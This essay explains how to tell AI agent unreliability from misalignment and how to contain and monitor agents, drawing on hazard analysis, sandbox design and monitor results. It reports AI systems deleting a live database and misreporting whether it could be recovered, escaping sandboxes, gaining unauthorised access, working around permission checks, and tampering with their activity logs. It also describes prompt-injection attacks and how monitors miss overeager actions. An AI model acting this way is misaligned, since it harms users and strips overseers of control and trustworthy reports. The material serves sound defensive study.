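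When an agent breaks its user's explicit rule, that is evidence of misalignment if the agent understood the rule and pursued something else. If the rule dropped out of the agent's working history, as in the case of Summer Yue's inbox, it is a reliability failure. The compliance metric counts both. GPT-4o reads the record of each run and marks which rules the agent broke, but it does not have to establish why. One τ-bench rule forbids the agent to give in to emotional appeals or false claims of authority, so the study covers a little manipulation even though it excludes attacks.

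An agent's reported confidence is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that reports 95% confidence after mishandling a refund may have failed to detect the mistake, or it may be giving the answer that users like to hear. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers can compare the reported figure with another signal, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced. If those probabilities predict failure much better than the reported figure does, the model has relevant information that its report leaves out. This would not prove an intention to mislead, because the model may be unable to express that information in its report. Users of commercial models usually can't see the probabilities, which is why Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents to state their confidence.

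An agent can also score well without doing what people intended. When the Princeton team audited its test software, it found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that held the GAIA answers. The team has since blocked such sites. An agent that did this on every run would have been accurate, consistent and justifiably confident without doing the task the researchers meant to set.

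### The Replit deletion

The same event can count as a reliability failure or an alignment failure. In July 2025, a Replit agent working for Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, wiped a live database during a code freeze. Rabanser and colleagues list the case among failures that their metrics could have exposed before release. They argue that tests of harm severity would have revealed a tendency towards irreversible actions, and that tests of prompt robustness would have shown whether the agent still obeyed a ban on deletion when it was worded differently. This is a judgement in hindsight, because they did not run the tests on Replit's agent.

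Lemkin's account makes the agent look misaligned. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports before the deletion. Afterwards it told him restoring the database was impossible, but the restoration worked. Two days later it broke another freeze within seconds. An agent whose main goal was to make its work look successful, even by misleading its user, could have done all of this.

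An unreliable agent could also have done this. Fortune reported that the agent said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, so it may have misread the state of the database. It may also have been guessing about the restoration. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, said that the rollback feature covered database changes, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to the internal documentation on backups and rollback. Language models often invent data when they lack real data. The second broken freeze suggests that the first was not a chance event, but a fault in how the product passed instructions to the agent would also recur. The agent's confession, like the PocketOS agent's, does not establish whether unreliability was the cause.

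Better evidence would start with the agent's written reasoning from just before the deletion. If it mentioned the freeze and gave a reason to override it, a wrong aim would become more likely. If it did not mention the freeze at all, a lost instruction would. Engineers could then restore the system to its earlier state and run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time:

- If the deletions stop once the queries return data, the agent probably misread the empty results.
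- If the false statement about recovery disappears once the agent can read the documentation, ignorance probably caused it.
- If the agent invents data only when it would otherwise have to report a failure, the cause looks more like an aim of appearing successful.

The answer matters to whoever retrains the model, but less to Replit's customers, because the main fix that the company's chief executive announced, automatically separating practice databases from live ones, protects the live data whichever explanation is correct.

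### Whether alignment training improves reliability

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with example answers and human preferences. Researchers often call this second stage alignment training, although it brings a model closer to what raters prefer, which is not always what users need. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this training makes models more consistent but worse at signalling doubt.

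Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of plausible next steps a model has at each point in its output. Alignment training cut that number by a factor of two to five, which makes the output more stable.

That stability extends to mistakes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five fairly small open-weight models on 22,267 factual questions before and after this training. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the words of its answer. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common after training. For Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768, while equally confident right answers rose from 1,885 to 5,140, so the share of its near-certain answers that were wrong went from 2.6% to 25.6%. When the researchers sampled again, the trained models repeated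 the same false answer for 68.4% of their confident errors. A deployer who checks answers by repeating the question would therefore miss most of these errors.

The chat format caused some of the increase, but without it, the three trained models that Huang and colleagues checked still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the untrained ones.

Models may be overconfident because of how they are trained and tested. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research finding that the reward models used to score answers during training often favour confident answers, whether or not they are right. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so models always score better on average by guessing.

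Training a model to sound warm can also reduce its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained models on replies that had been rewritten to sound warmer, with instructions to leave every fact unchanged. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'.

Rabanser and colleagues' findings suggest the opposite. They found that recent models' stated confidence tracks their success much better than older models' did, and they credit alignment training with reducing overconfidence. But they compared newer models with older ones, not the same model before and after training, and they acknowledge they cannot confirm what companies do in training. They also measured what agents report about finished work, whereas Huang and colleagues measured the probabilities models assign to each word.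 Both results could hold if developers have taught their newest models to report doubt that the word probabilities no longer show.

The harm seems avoidable. Huang and colleagues changed the training method to limit how strongly a model can favour one answer over another. This cut confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with the standard method, without reducing performance on the reasoning tests they used.

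### Reliability in the service of a bad aim

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can score well on their reliability metrics and still pursue aims its user never intended. The qualities that make a well-meaning agent safer can also make a misaligned one more dangerous. A consistent misaligned agent pursues its aim on every run instead of occasionally. A robust one can continue with its plan after a failed login or a tool timeout. One that can judge its own chances can wait until it is likely to succeed.

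Small improvements in the reliability of each step compound over long tasks. If each step of a 20-step plan has a 90% chance of success, and one failed step ruins the plan, the whole plan succeeds 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Greater reliability helps an agent steal a customer database as much as it helps an agent move one to a new server.

This argument applies to only some of the twelve metrics. An agent that actually obeys its constraints, and whose failures do little damage, is safer whatever its other goals. Consistency can also make harmful actions easier to find in testing, unless the agent consistently behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

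Whether more reliability is worth having depends on how likely the agent is to have a bad aim and how much damage it could do. Suppose the improvement from 90% to 99% per step saves a company $100,000 a year in accidents, and a successful theft would cost it $10 million. The improvement raises the expected loss from each attempted theft by about $7 million, so it does more harm than good if the chance of an attempt in a given year is above about 1.4%. If the company restricts what the agent can reach so that a theft would cost at most $1 million, the threshold rises to about 14%.

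## Limiting what an agent can reach

Safety engineers often have to build a safe system around a part they cannot fully trust. Pumps fail and pilots misread dials, so engineers design the rest of the plant or aircraft to keep one such failure from killing anyone. A company can treat its coding agent the same way. It can assume the agent may attempt anything, work out which attempts would cause a loss, and have other software block them. The company can do this without first settling whether the agent has a bad aim or is merely erratic.

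### Working backwards from the losses

Engineers in aviation and automated driving use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to work out which limits a system needs. Many older methods look for components that might break, but STPA also covers accidents in which every component works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator whose brake pedals broke, although the pedals in the real aircraft did not. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, and without that cue pilots braked harder and for longer. The best remedy was to improve the software.

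The method has four steps, and the first is to list losses and hazards. A loss means losing anything that a stakeholder values, such as a life, equipment or the secrecy of some data. For the company with the coding agent, the list would include losing customer records and leaking them. Customers are stakeholders too, so a careful analyst would also list customers losing their proof of warranty, which the managers in the earlier example overlooked.

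A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material for the wind to carry, so the release is the hazard. For the coding agent, one hazard is that work on the practice system can change live data. Another is that customer data is stored where outsiders can read it.

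Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes as hazards. They would exclude "brake failure", for example, because it names a component and draws attention away from other ways a vehicle might fail to stop. By the same rule, "the agent is misaligned" is a possible cause of several hazards rather than a hazard itself, and it comes up only in the last step of the analysis.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. An engineer instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the database, and error messages and test results come back. At PocketOS, drawing everything each command affects might have shown beforehand that the practice system was linked to the live data.

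In the third step, the analyst goes through each command and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, turns the answers into constraints almost mechanically. If giving a command under certain conditions causes a hazard, the constraint is that the controller shall not give that command under those conditions. For the coding agent, the results might look like this:

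| How a command becomes unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when needed | It restructures the database without making a backup | Other software makes a backup before any restructuring |
| The agent gives it when it does harm | It deletes live records while working on the practice system | The agent's login cannot delete live records |
| The timing or order is wrong | It deletes the old table before the copy has finished | Deletion stays locked until a check confirms the copy |
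| It stops too soon or goes on too long | It continues a clean-up after removing all the test data | The clean-up stops after a fixed number of records |

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) expect wrong timing and wrong duration to be particularly hard to deal with in AI systems, because an AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. This happened at PocketOS.

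The fourth step is to ask why an unsafe command might occur, and why a safe one might have no effect. The agent might have a different goal from the one its designers assumed, or it might have lost an instruction. A tool might have reported the wrong database name. An engineer might also have left an old login with full permissions in a file the agent can read, which would defeat the constraint in the table's second row. Each cause suggests a further safeguard, but a login that really cannot delete live records protects those records from the first three.

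Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no method of hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard. This gap is more serious with an agent than with a pump, because a capable agent may search for routes that the analyst never considered. Security engineers partly make up for this with least privilege, which means allowing only the actions that the task needs instead of trying to list and forbid the dangerous ones.

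### Safe AI and safe use of AI

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that very little of the effort should go into the untrusted part itself. They contrast "safe AI", which means making the model trustworthy, with "safe use of AI", which means engineering the whole system so that it stays safe when the model is wrong. They observe that developers drift from safe use of AI towards safe AI as AI takes over more of a system's functions, and they think this is the wrong direction.

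Engineers can vouch for conventional software because they know exactly how it works. Nobody knows exactly how a large neural network works, so Bloomfield and Rushby would treat it as an untrusted black box and have a guard check its outputs while the system runs. The guard can be conventional software or, where the job needs AI (recognising a pedestrian, for instance), a second AI built differently from the first. They argue that training cannot replace the guard, because a language model has "huge numbers of individually rare defects" and no realistic amount of correction will remove them all.

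A system is easiest to guard when it has one specific purpose. The designers of a logistics system can list the harms it might do, estimate how bad they are, and work out how dependable each part must be. A general-purpose agent that writes software or answers letters is much harder to guard, because a correct result is hard to define. Bloomfield and Rushby admit this, and the coding agent is one such system. But to limit an agent's access, designers only need to state what must not happen. "The agent never deletes live records" is easy to state and check, even if nobody can define good code.

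Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers "should stop trying to align AI models", which goes further than their argument supports. If training cannot remove every defect, a company needs external limits, but removing most of the defects could still be very useful. Even they describe internal tuning as welcome and necessary, though insufficient.

They also had in mind systems "only a little more powerful" than those of October 2025, and models are now well beyond that level. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model completed a formal, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Safeguards that work against a less capable agent may not work against one that can solve problems this difficult.

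### Rules on where information may go

Limiting access is simplest when the company can withhold something completely. Often it can't, because the agent needs the customer records for one part of its work and an internet connection for another. An agent with both could send the records outside the company. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk with information-flow rules, which restrict where data may go after the agent has read it.

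In one example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. With the user's consent, the agent moves the meeting, but it then emails the colleagues involved and tells them the reason. No attacker is involved, and all three tools work as intended.

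Doshi and colleagues apply an adapted form of STPA. They list what each person wants from the system and turn each wish into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak. The colleagues value prompt notice, so another is a late message. From these the researchers derive two rules precise enough for software to check:

- An email must not contain anything that is private from its recipient, and information derived from private information is at least as private.
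- The agent must follow every change to an event with one email to each person attending.

A separate software checker then examines each tool call before it takes effect. It needs labels on the data and the tools. The coding agent's company could label its customer table "private" and a tool that posts to the web "writes externally", and the checker would refuse any call that carried data from the first to the second. The checker can also require a step, as the second rule does, allow a harmless call without comment, or ask the user when a label is uncertain. The decision does not depend on the agent's reasons for making the call.

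Language models make such labels hard to use, because everything the agent reads goes into one working text. Once a private record is in that text, it may influence anything the agent writes afterwards. The safest policy is to treat all later output as private. Under that policy, the calendar agent could not send any email after listing the user's events, even to tell colleagues that their meeting had moved, so obeying the first rule would break the second. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email. This keeps the agent more useful, but someone has to decide which events are unrelated.

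They tested the idea on a formal model of the system, using a program that tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and harmless sequences, such as moving an event and notifying the people invited, were still possible.

This proof covers a simplified description, and the researchers had not yet built the checker for a real agent. It also assumes that the labels are correct. If the appointment is mislabeled "public", the email goes out. A company can vouch for the labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need trusted vendors or some form of certification. Doshi and colleagues accept that agents under such rules will be less autonomous and less useful. They recommend building agents for narrow tasks, because it is easier to state what such agents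 must never do, and they think some high-stakes settings should have no agent.

### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, shows how a developer makes these choices in deployed products. It divides the risks by source. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. The model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. An outsider may also attack the agent, for instance by prompt injection, an attempt to redirect the agent with instructions hidden in material it reads.

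Anthropic puts defences in three places. Limits on the environment restrict which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. Defences in the model, such as training and standing instructions, change what the agent tends to do but not what it can do. The third set of defences covers outside content that reaches the agent through websites and connected tools. Checking a tool's code is not enough, because a sound tool can still fetch a document with hostile instructions in it, and a tool that runs on someone else's server can change after the company approves it. Anthropic advises trying unfamiliar tools on fake data first.

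Its three products limit the environment in different ways:

| Design | Product | What the agent can reach | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server container | claude.ai, a chat service that can also run code | A workspace on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session | No permanent workspace and no access to the user's own files |
| Restricted local workspace | Claude Code, for programmers | It can read files, but can write only in the workspace and has no network access by default | Users must understand commands well enough to judge exceptions |
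| Virtual machine | Claude Cowork, for general office work | A folder the user selects, plus any connections the user adds | A slower start, and less visibility for the company's security staff |

The container is the most restrictive design. An agent inside it can do almost no damage to the user, but it also can't repair a program on the user's computer.

Claude Code has to work on the user's computer. At first it asked permission for every command and file change, on the assumption that programmers could judge the requests, but within weeks users were approving them with less and less attention. Anthropic then added a restricted workspace, which reduces the damage the agent could do and lets it work largely without interrupting the user. Permission requests fell by 84%.

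Most users of Cowork are not programmers, and Anthropic did not want their safety to depend on reading the agent's commands. Cowork therefore uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The machine contains the folder the user has chosen but not the user's passwords. The user or an administrator can make a folder read-only, or allow the agent to change files but not delete them.

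Stronger isolation made Cowork less reliable. In its first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic kept code execution inside the machine but moved the part that plans and talks to the user outside. The agent can now help with a fault instead of freezing, and Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the machine still restricts the code.

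Isolation also made monitoring harder. Many companies run security software that monitors every program on their computers, but it cannot monitor what happens inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect a log of events afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

In all three products, the standard isolation software held, while some of the parts that Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic attributes the difference to the many years attackers have spent testing the standard software. Three of the weaknesses that outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 took effect before the limits applied and before the user had agreed to anything.

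### Why limits work whatever the cause

In an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026, one of its researchers posed as an attacker and sent an employee a message that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. The employee passed the enclosed instructions to Claude Code. Most of the instructions were routine, but one would send the employee's access credentials outside the company. Anthropic repeated the run 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of them.

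It would be odd to call this misalignment. Claude's defences against hostile instructions depend on noticing a departure from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions, so as far as Claude could tell, it was doing its job. Claude wasn't erratic either. It did the same thing almost every time, so repeating the task and taking a majority vote would have produced the same mistake.

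Anthropic argues that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. This is debatable, because a careful contractor might have asked why anyone outside needed the credentials, and training could make a model ask that more often. But the attacker would then write a more convincing message. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have prevented the theft. If the agent can't reach the credentials, or the network blocks the transfer, the theft fails whether it was prompted by a deceived employee, a hostile document or the model itself.

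The exercise used a single set of instructions, so 24 out of 25 is not a general success rate for such attacks. Claude resists hostile instructions far better when they come from a document or a website. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt each one, the success rate rose to between 5% and 6%.

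That rise is, if anything, smaller than independent attempts would produce, since 100 attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed at least once 9.5% of the time. The model therefore resists attacks very well, but an attacker who can retry freely still succeeds in about one case in 18. An agent that reads thousands of web pages and emails a day gives attackers many opportunities to retry.

Repeated attempts do not weaken a limit on access. A password that is not in the agent's environment is as unavailable on the hundredth attempt as on the first. But a hole in the limit also stays open until somebody closes it, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Limits therefore need testing and repair even after months without an incident.

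### Access that the task requires

Limiting an agent's access can't protect the company from harm the agent does with access it needs. For example, a coding agent moving customer records to a new database has to write to the live system. Cowork's virtual machine protects everything outside the chosen folder, but Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could damage anything inside that folder.

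Least privilege reduces this problem by giving an agent only the access each task requires. The coding agent needs the program files and a practice database with invented customers to repair a payment page. If it is reporting on sales, it needs to read the live database but not change it. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to the live system. How long the access lasts also matters. Cowork's agent gets a temporary credential for each session, which an administrator can cancel without affecting the user's own credential.

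How much restricting access saves depends on which tasks go wrong. In the earlier example, the agent's four harmful attempts in 10,000 tasks cost an expected $100,000 a year. Suppose only 200 of those tasks require write access to the live database, and the company grants it only for those. If harmful attempts are spread evenly over all the tasks, the expected loss falls to $2,000. But an agent is more likely to delete the wrong records when its task involves moving or deleting records. If two of the four attempts happen during those 200 tasks, the expected loss is still $50,000.

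Permissions can also allow more than the person granting them intended. Cowork limits the internet addresses that its agent can contact, but it must allow Anthropic's own service because the product depends on it. An outside researcher showed that hostile instructions in a file could lead Claude to send the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter let the files through because the address was on the approved list, even though the virtual machine worked as designed. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own credential. It concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there.

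In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connected, as was its normal practice at the time, so the model could reach it without breaking out of any containment. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves the internet connected by default in such tests.

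In other tests the intended limit was not in force. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the misconfigured internet connection mentioned earlier, which led to four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of tests that might have had internet access. That search missed a further set of records, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Checking the connection before the tests would have taken far less work. A deployer can check a limit by trying a forbidden action from inside the agent's environment and confirming that it fails.

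Companies also face steady pressure to give agents more access. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine at Anthropic because it makes developers more productive. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but each failure could now do more damage.

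### How alignment lightens the load

How strong a company's limits need to be depends on how often the agent pushes against them. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, but Anthropic finds them better at reaching a goal by unexpected routes, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, apparently with no other purpose. If a model stops when it meets a restriction, it matters less how well the restriction was built.

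Anthropic measured this tendency in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened so that the model could get out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), did so in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

If a sandbox stopped 99% of escape attempts, Mythos 5 would get out 0.39% of the time in the same scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 would get out 0.031% of the time. To bring Mythos 5 down to the lower rate, the sandbox would have to stop 99.92% of its attempts, letting through about one-thirteenth as many as before. This calculation assumes that both models' attempts are equally hard to stop. It may understate the escape rate of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic calls its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering,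 because that model's attempts could be harder to stop.

Mythos 5.2 seems to have become less inclined to leave the sandbox while remaining very able to look for a way out. On a test of finding known software flaws, it rediscovered 89.6% of them, more than Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. The two versions of Mythos may differ in many ways, so comparing them does not show which change in training was responsible for the improvement.

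A more serious doubt is whether the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. In 43% of the records from Anthropic's general audits of behaviour, Mythos 5.2's internal activity indicated that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Those audits were separate from the sandbox scenarios, but if a similar awareness affected behaviour in the scenarios, some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better recognition of tests.

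Evidence from ordinary work is less open to that objection. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety checks or faulty permission controls, or started helper agents with their permission checks disabled. Sometimes it had overstated what the user had authorised. In each case the model was trying to complete the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal. This rate is not comparable with the 3.1%, because most everyday tasks give a model no reason to test its limits. At this rate, a company whose agents produce a million outputs a year would see fewer than 100 such workarounds, but the rate includes only those that Anthropic's monitoring caught.

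## Watching what an agent does and why

When an agent's task requires it to change live customer records, its login permissions can't allow correct changes while blocking harmful ones. The company therefore has to catch a bad command before it runs, or soon enough afterwards to repair the damage.

Monitoring has four steps. Software records what the agent does, including its commands, the replies it gets and sometimes the reasoning it writes as it plans. A rule, a person or another AI model then scores each action's risk of harm. Doubtful actions go to a more careful judge, such as an engineer or a more expensive model. Finally, a person or program blocks the command, stops the agent, cancels its login or restores a backup. For a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, this last step needs to be automatic.

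A monitor can stop an action without establishing its cause. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can detect, so monitoring protects against unreliable agents as well as misaligned ones.

### People who approve almost everything

The simplest monitor is a person who approves each action. Claude Code originally relied on this, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they could object when they read what they were asked to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

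Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request on screen with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

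The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own customer database might review commands more carefully. Anthropic was also making the case for a product. Still, the gap is very large. Keeping the human reviewers as well as the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

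Claude Code's restricted workspace cut requests for human approval by 84%, which should help because people oversee an agent better when they have fewer decisions to make. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A cheap check before a costly one

It would cost a company too much to have its best model or best engineer examine every action. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes tiered monitoring instead. A cheap check examines every action and misses very little, but it raises many false alarms. The actions it flags go to slower, more precise checks. Low-consequence actions go through at almost no cost, which leaves more effort for actions that are both consequential and hard to interpret. The cheap check also has to detect when its judgment is uncertain, and language models do this unevenly.

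Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system for monitoring an agent's actions. Actions that only read or search run unchecked, and so do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo those edits. Another Claude model checks almost every other action before it runs. The model first gives a one-word verdict, and it is instructed to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

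Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In one case, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials it could use.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
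| Quick verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but also discards about 11% of the real catches. It reviews only the actions that the first check flagged, so the first check has to be overcautious.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and continues the session by looking for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. These thresholds also limit how many times an agent can try variations of the same harmful action.

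The check therefore misses about 17% of overeager actions, but with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It can also be much higher on difficult cases. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three products on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Code's checker missed 67% of them, OpenAI Codex's missed 92%, and Qwen Code's missed 80%.

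Clearer information about the user's wishes reduced errors far more than a stronger model did. Adding an explicit statement of what the agent was authorised to do cut the miss rate to 8% for Claude Code, to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and to 20% for Qwen Code. Wrong blocks by Claude Code's checker fell from 42% to 2%. Switching to a stronger model from the same vendor did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It seemed to for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the product blocks any action without a verdict.

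Anthropic's own analysis supports this. In most of the misses it examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. A deployer can easily reduce this problem by writing down which systems the agent may and may not change. This limits what the monitor treats as authorised, just as least privilege limits what the login can access.

### Why most alarms are false

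Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. The share of alarms that are real depends on how many actions of each kind there are:

share of alarms that are real = harmful actions caught ÷ (harmful actions caught + harmless actions flagged)

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a year, ten of which are harmful. At Anthropic's published rates, the two-stage check would block about eight of the harmful actions and about 4,000 harmless ones (0.4%), so only about one in 500 blocked actions would be harmful.

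Some of those false alarms come from the agent's own erratic behaviour, such as trying several wrong table names or repeatedly deleting and rebuilding its temporary files. These actions are harmless but look suspicious. Suppose a more reliable agent took them so much less often that the false-alarm rate fell to 0.04%.

| | Harmful actions caught, out of ten | False alarms | Alarms for each real one |
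|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict alone | 9.3 | 85,000 | 9,100 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 4,000 | 480 |
| Both stages, more reliable agent | 8.3 | 400 | 49 |

The last two rows have the same monitor, but an alarm in the last row is about ten times as likely to be real. Reliability makes monitoring more informative because unusual behaviour is a better sign of trouble in an agent that rarely behaves unusually.

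The tenfold improvement is an assumption, and the agent would still set off false alarms by taking risky actions that the user had authorised, however steady it was. A more reliable agent would also make fewer harmful mistakes. If the number of harmful actions fell from ten to three, about one alarm in 160 would be real. That is lower than one in 49 but still three times better than before, and the company would suffer seven fewer harmful actions.

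Anthropic faced the same problem on a larger scale when it searched 481 million records for cases of unauthorised access. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records, too many for any team of people to read, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again, one for every 2.3 million records flagged. That is encouraging, but four cases are a small test of whether the search would find an unknown one.

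### Keeping the agent visible

Containment can make monitoring harder. In Claude Cowork, for example, the virtual machine hides the agent from a company's security software. The logs administrators collect afterwards can be uninformative even when complete. As Anthropic points out, if a hostile document leads an agent to send data through an approved connection, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

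Deployers can reduce the conflict by monitoring at the boundary between the model and its tools. Claude Code and Cowork send their tool calls through intermediate software, which enforces the rules on files and networks and can inspect the results before the model reads them. A small, fast model can do the inspecting, which adds some delay but makes it possible to intervene before the agent acts on hostile instructions.

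AISI also added real-time monitoring after the hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until the monitoring was in place and it had reconsidered how it designs the tests.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers can't contain what they can't see. The claim is too strong when applied to a single limit, since an agent without a password can't use it whether or not anyone is watching. It is more convincing about containment over time, because permissions change, engineers misconfigure networks, and a company that isn't watching may not learn for months that a limit has stopped working.

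Monitoring also depends on containment, because a monitor needs records that the agent can't change. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of its internal work. The agents' written reasoning revealed what they were doing, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December study of monitoring. The outside evaluator METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with that reasoning. Storing logs where an agent can't access them would protect them even if its reasoning gave no warning.

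### Reading the agent's reasoning

A record of an agent's actions often leaves their purpose unclear. A coding agent that reads the whole customer table might be preparing a sales report or planning to steal the data. Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor that reads it may discover a harmful plan before the agent starts to carry it out.

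Claude Code's automated check deliberately excludes the agent's reasoning. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. When Anthropic also gave the check the agent's messages and tool results, it performed worse on overeager actions. But a check on actions will miss a harmful plan whose individual steps look innocent, so a company can also monitor the agent's reasoning, which may reveal such a plan.

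Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps only while that reasoning reflects what drives the model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that this monitoring depends on, and harm can get through if any one of them fails. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which can fail even when the reasoning is accurate, for instance because the monitor is too weak.

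Researchers expected some of the earlier links to weaken. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, could make the model's reasoning less readable. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could also teach the model to write for appearance. Even rewarding only the final answers might have this effect, because the same parts of the model produce both the reasoning and the answers.

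In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported reassuring evidence that leading models had little ability to control what their reasoning revealed. By November the company was less optimistic. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models with better initial training on text or certain design changes could solve more problems without writing out any reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but the researchers concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

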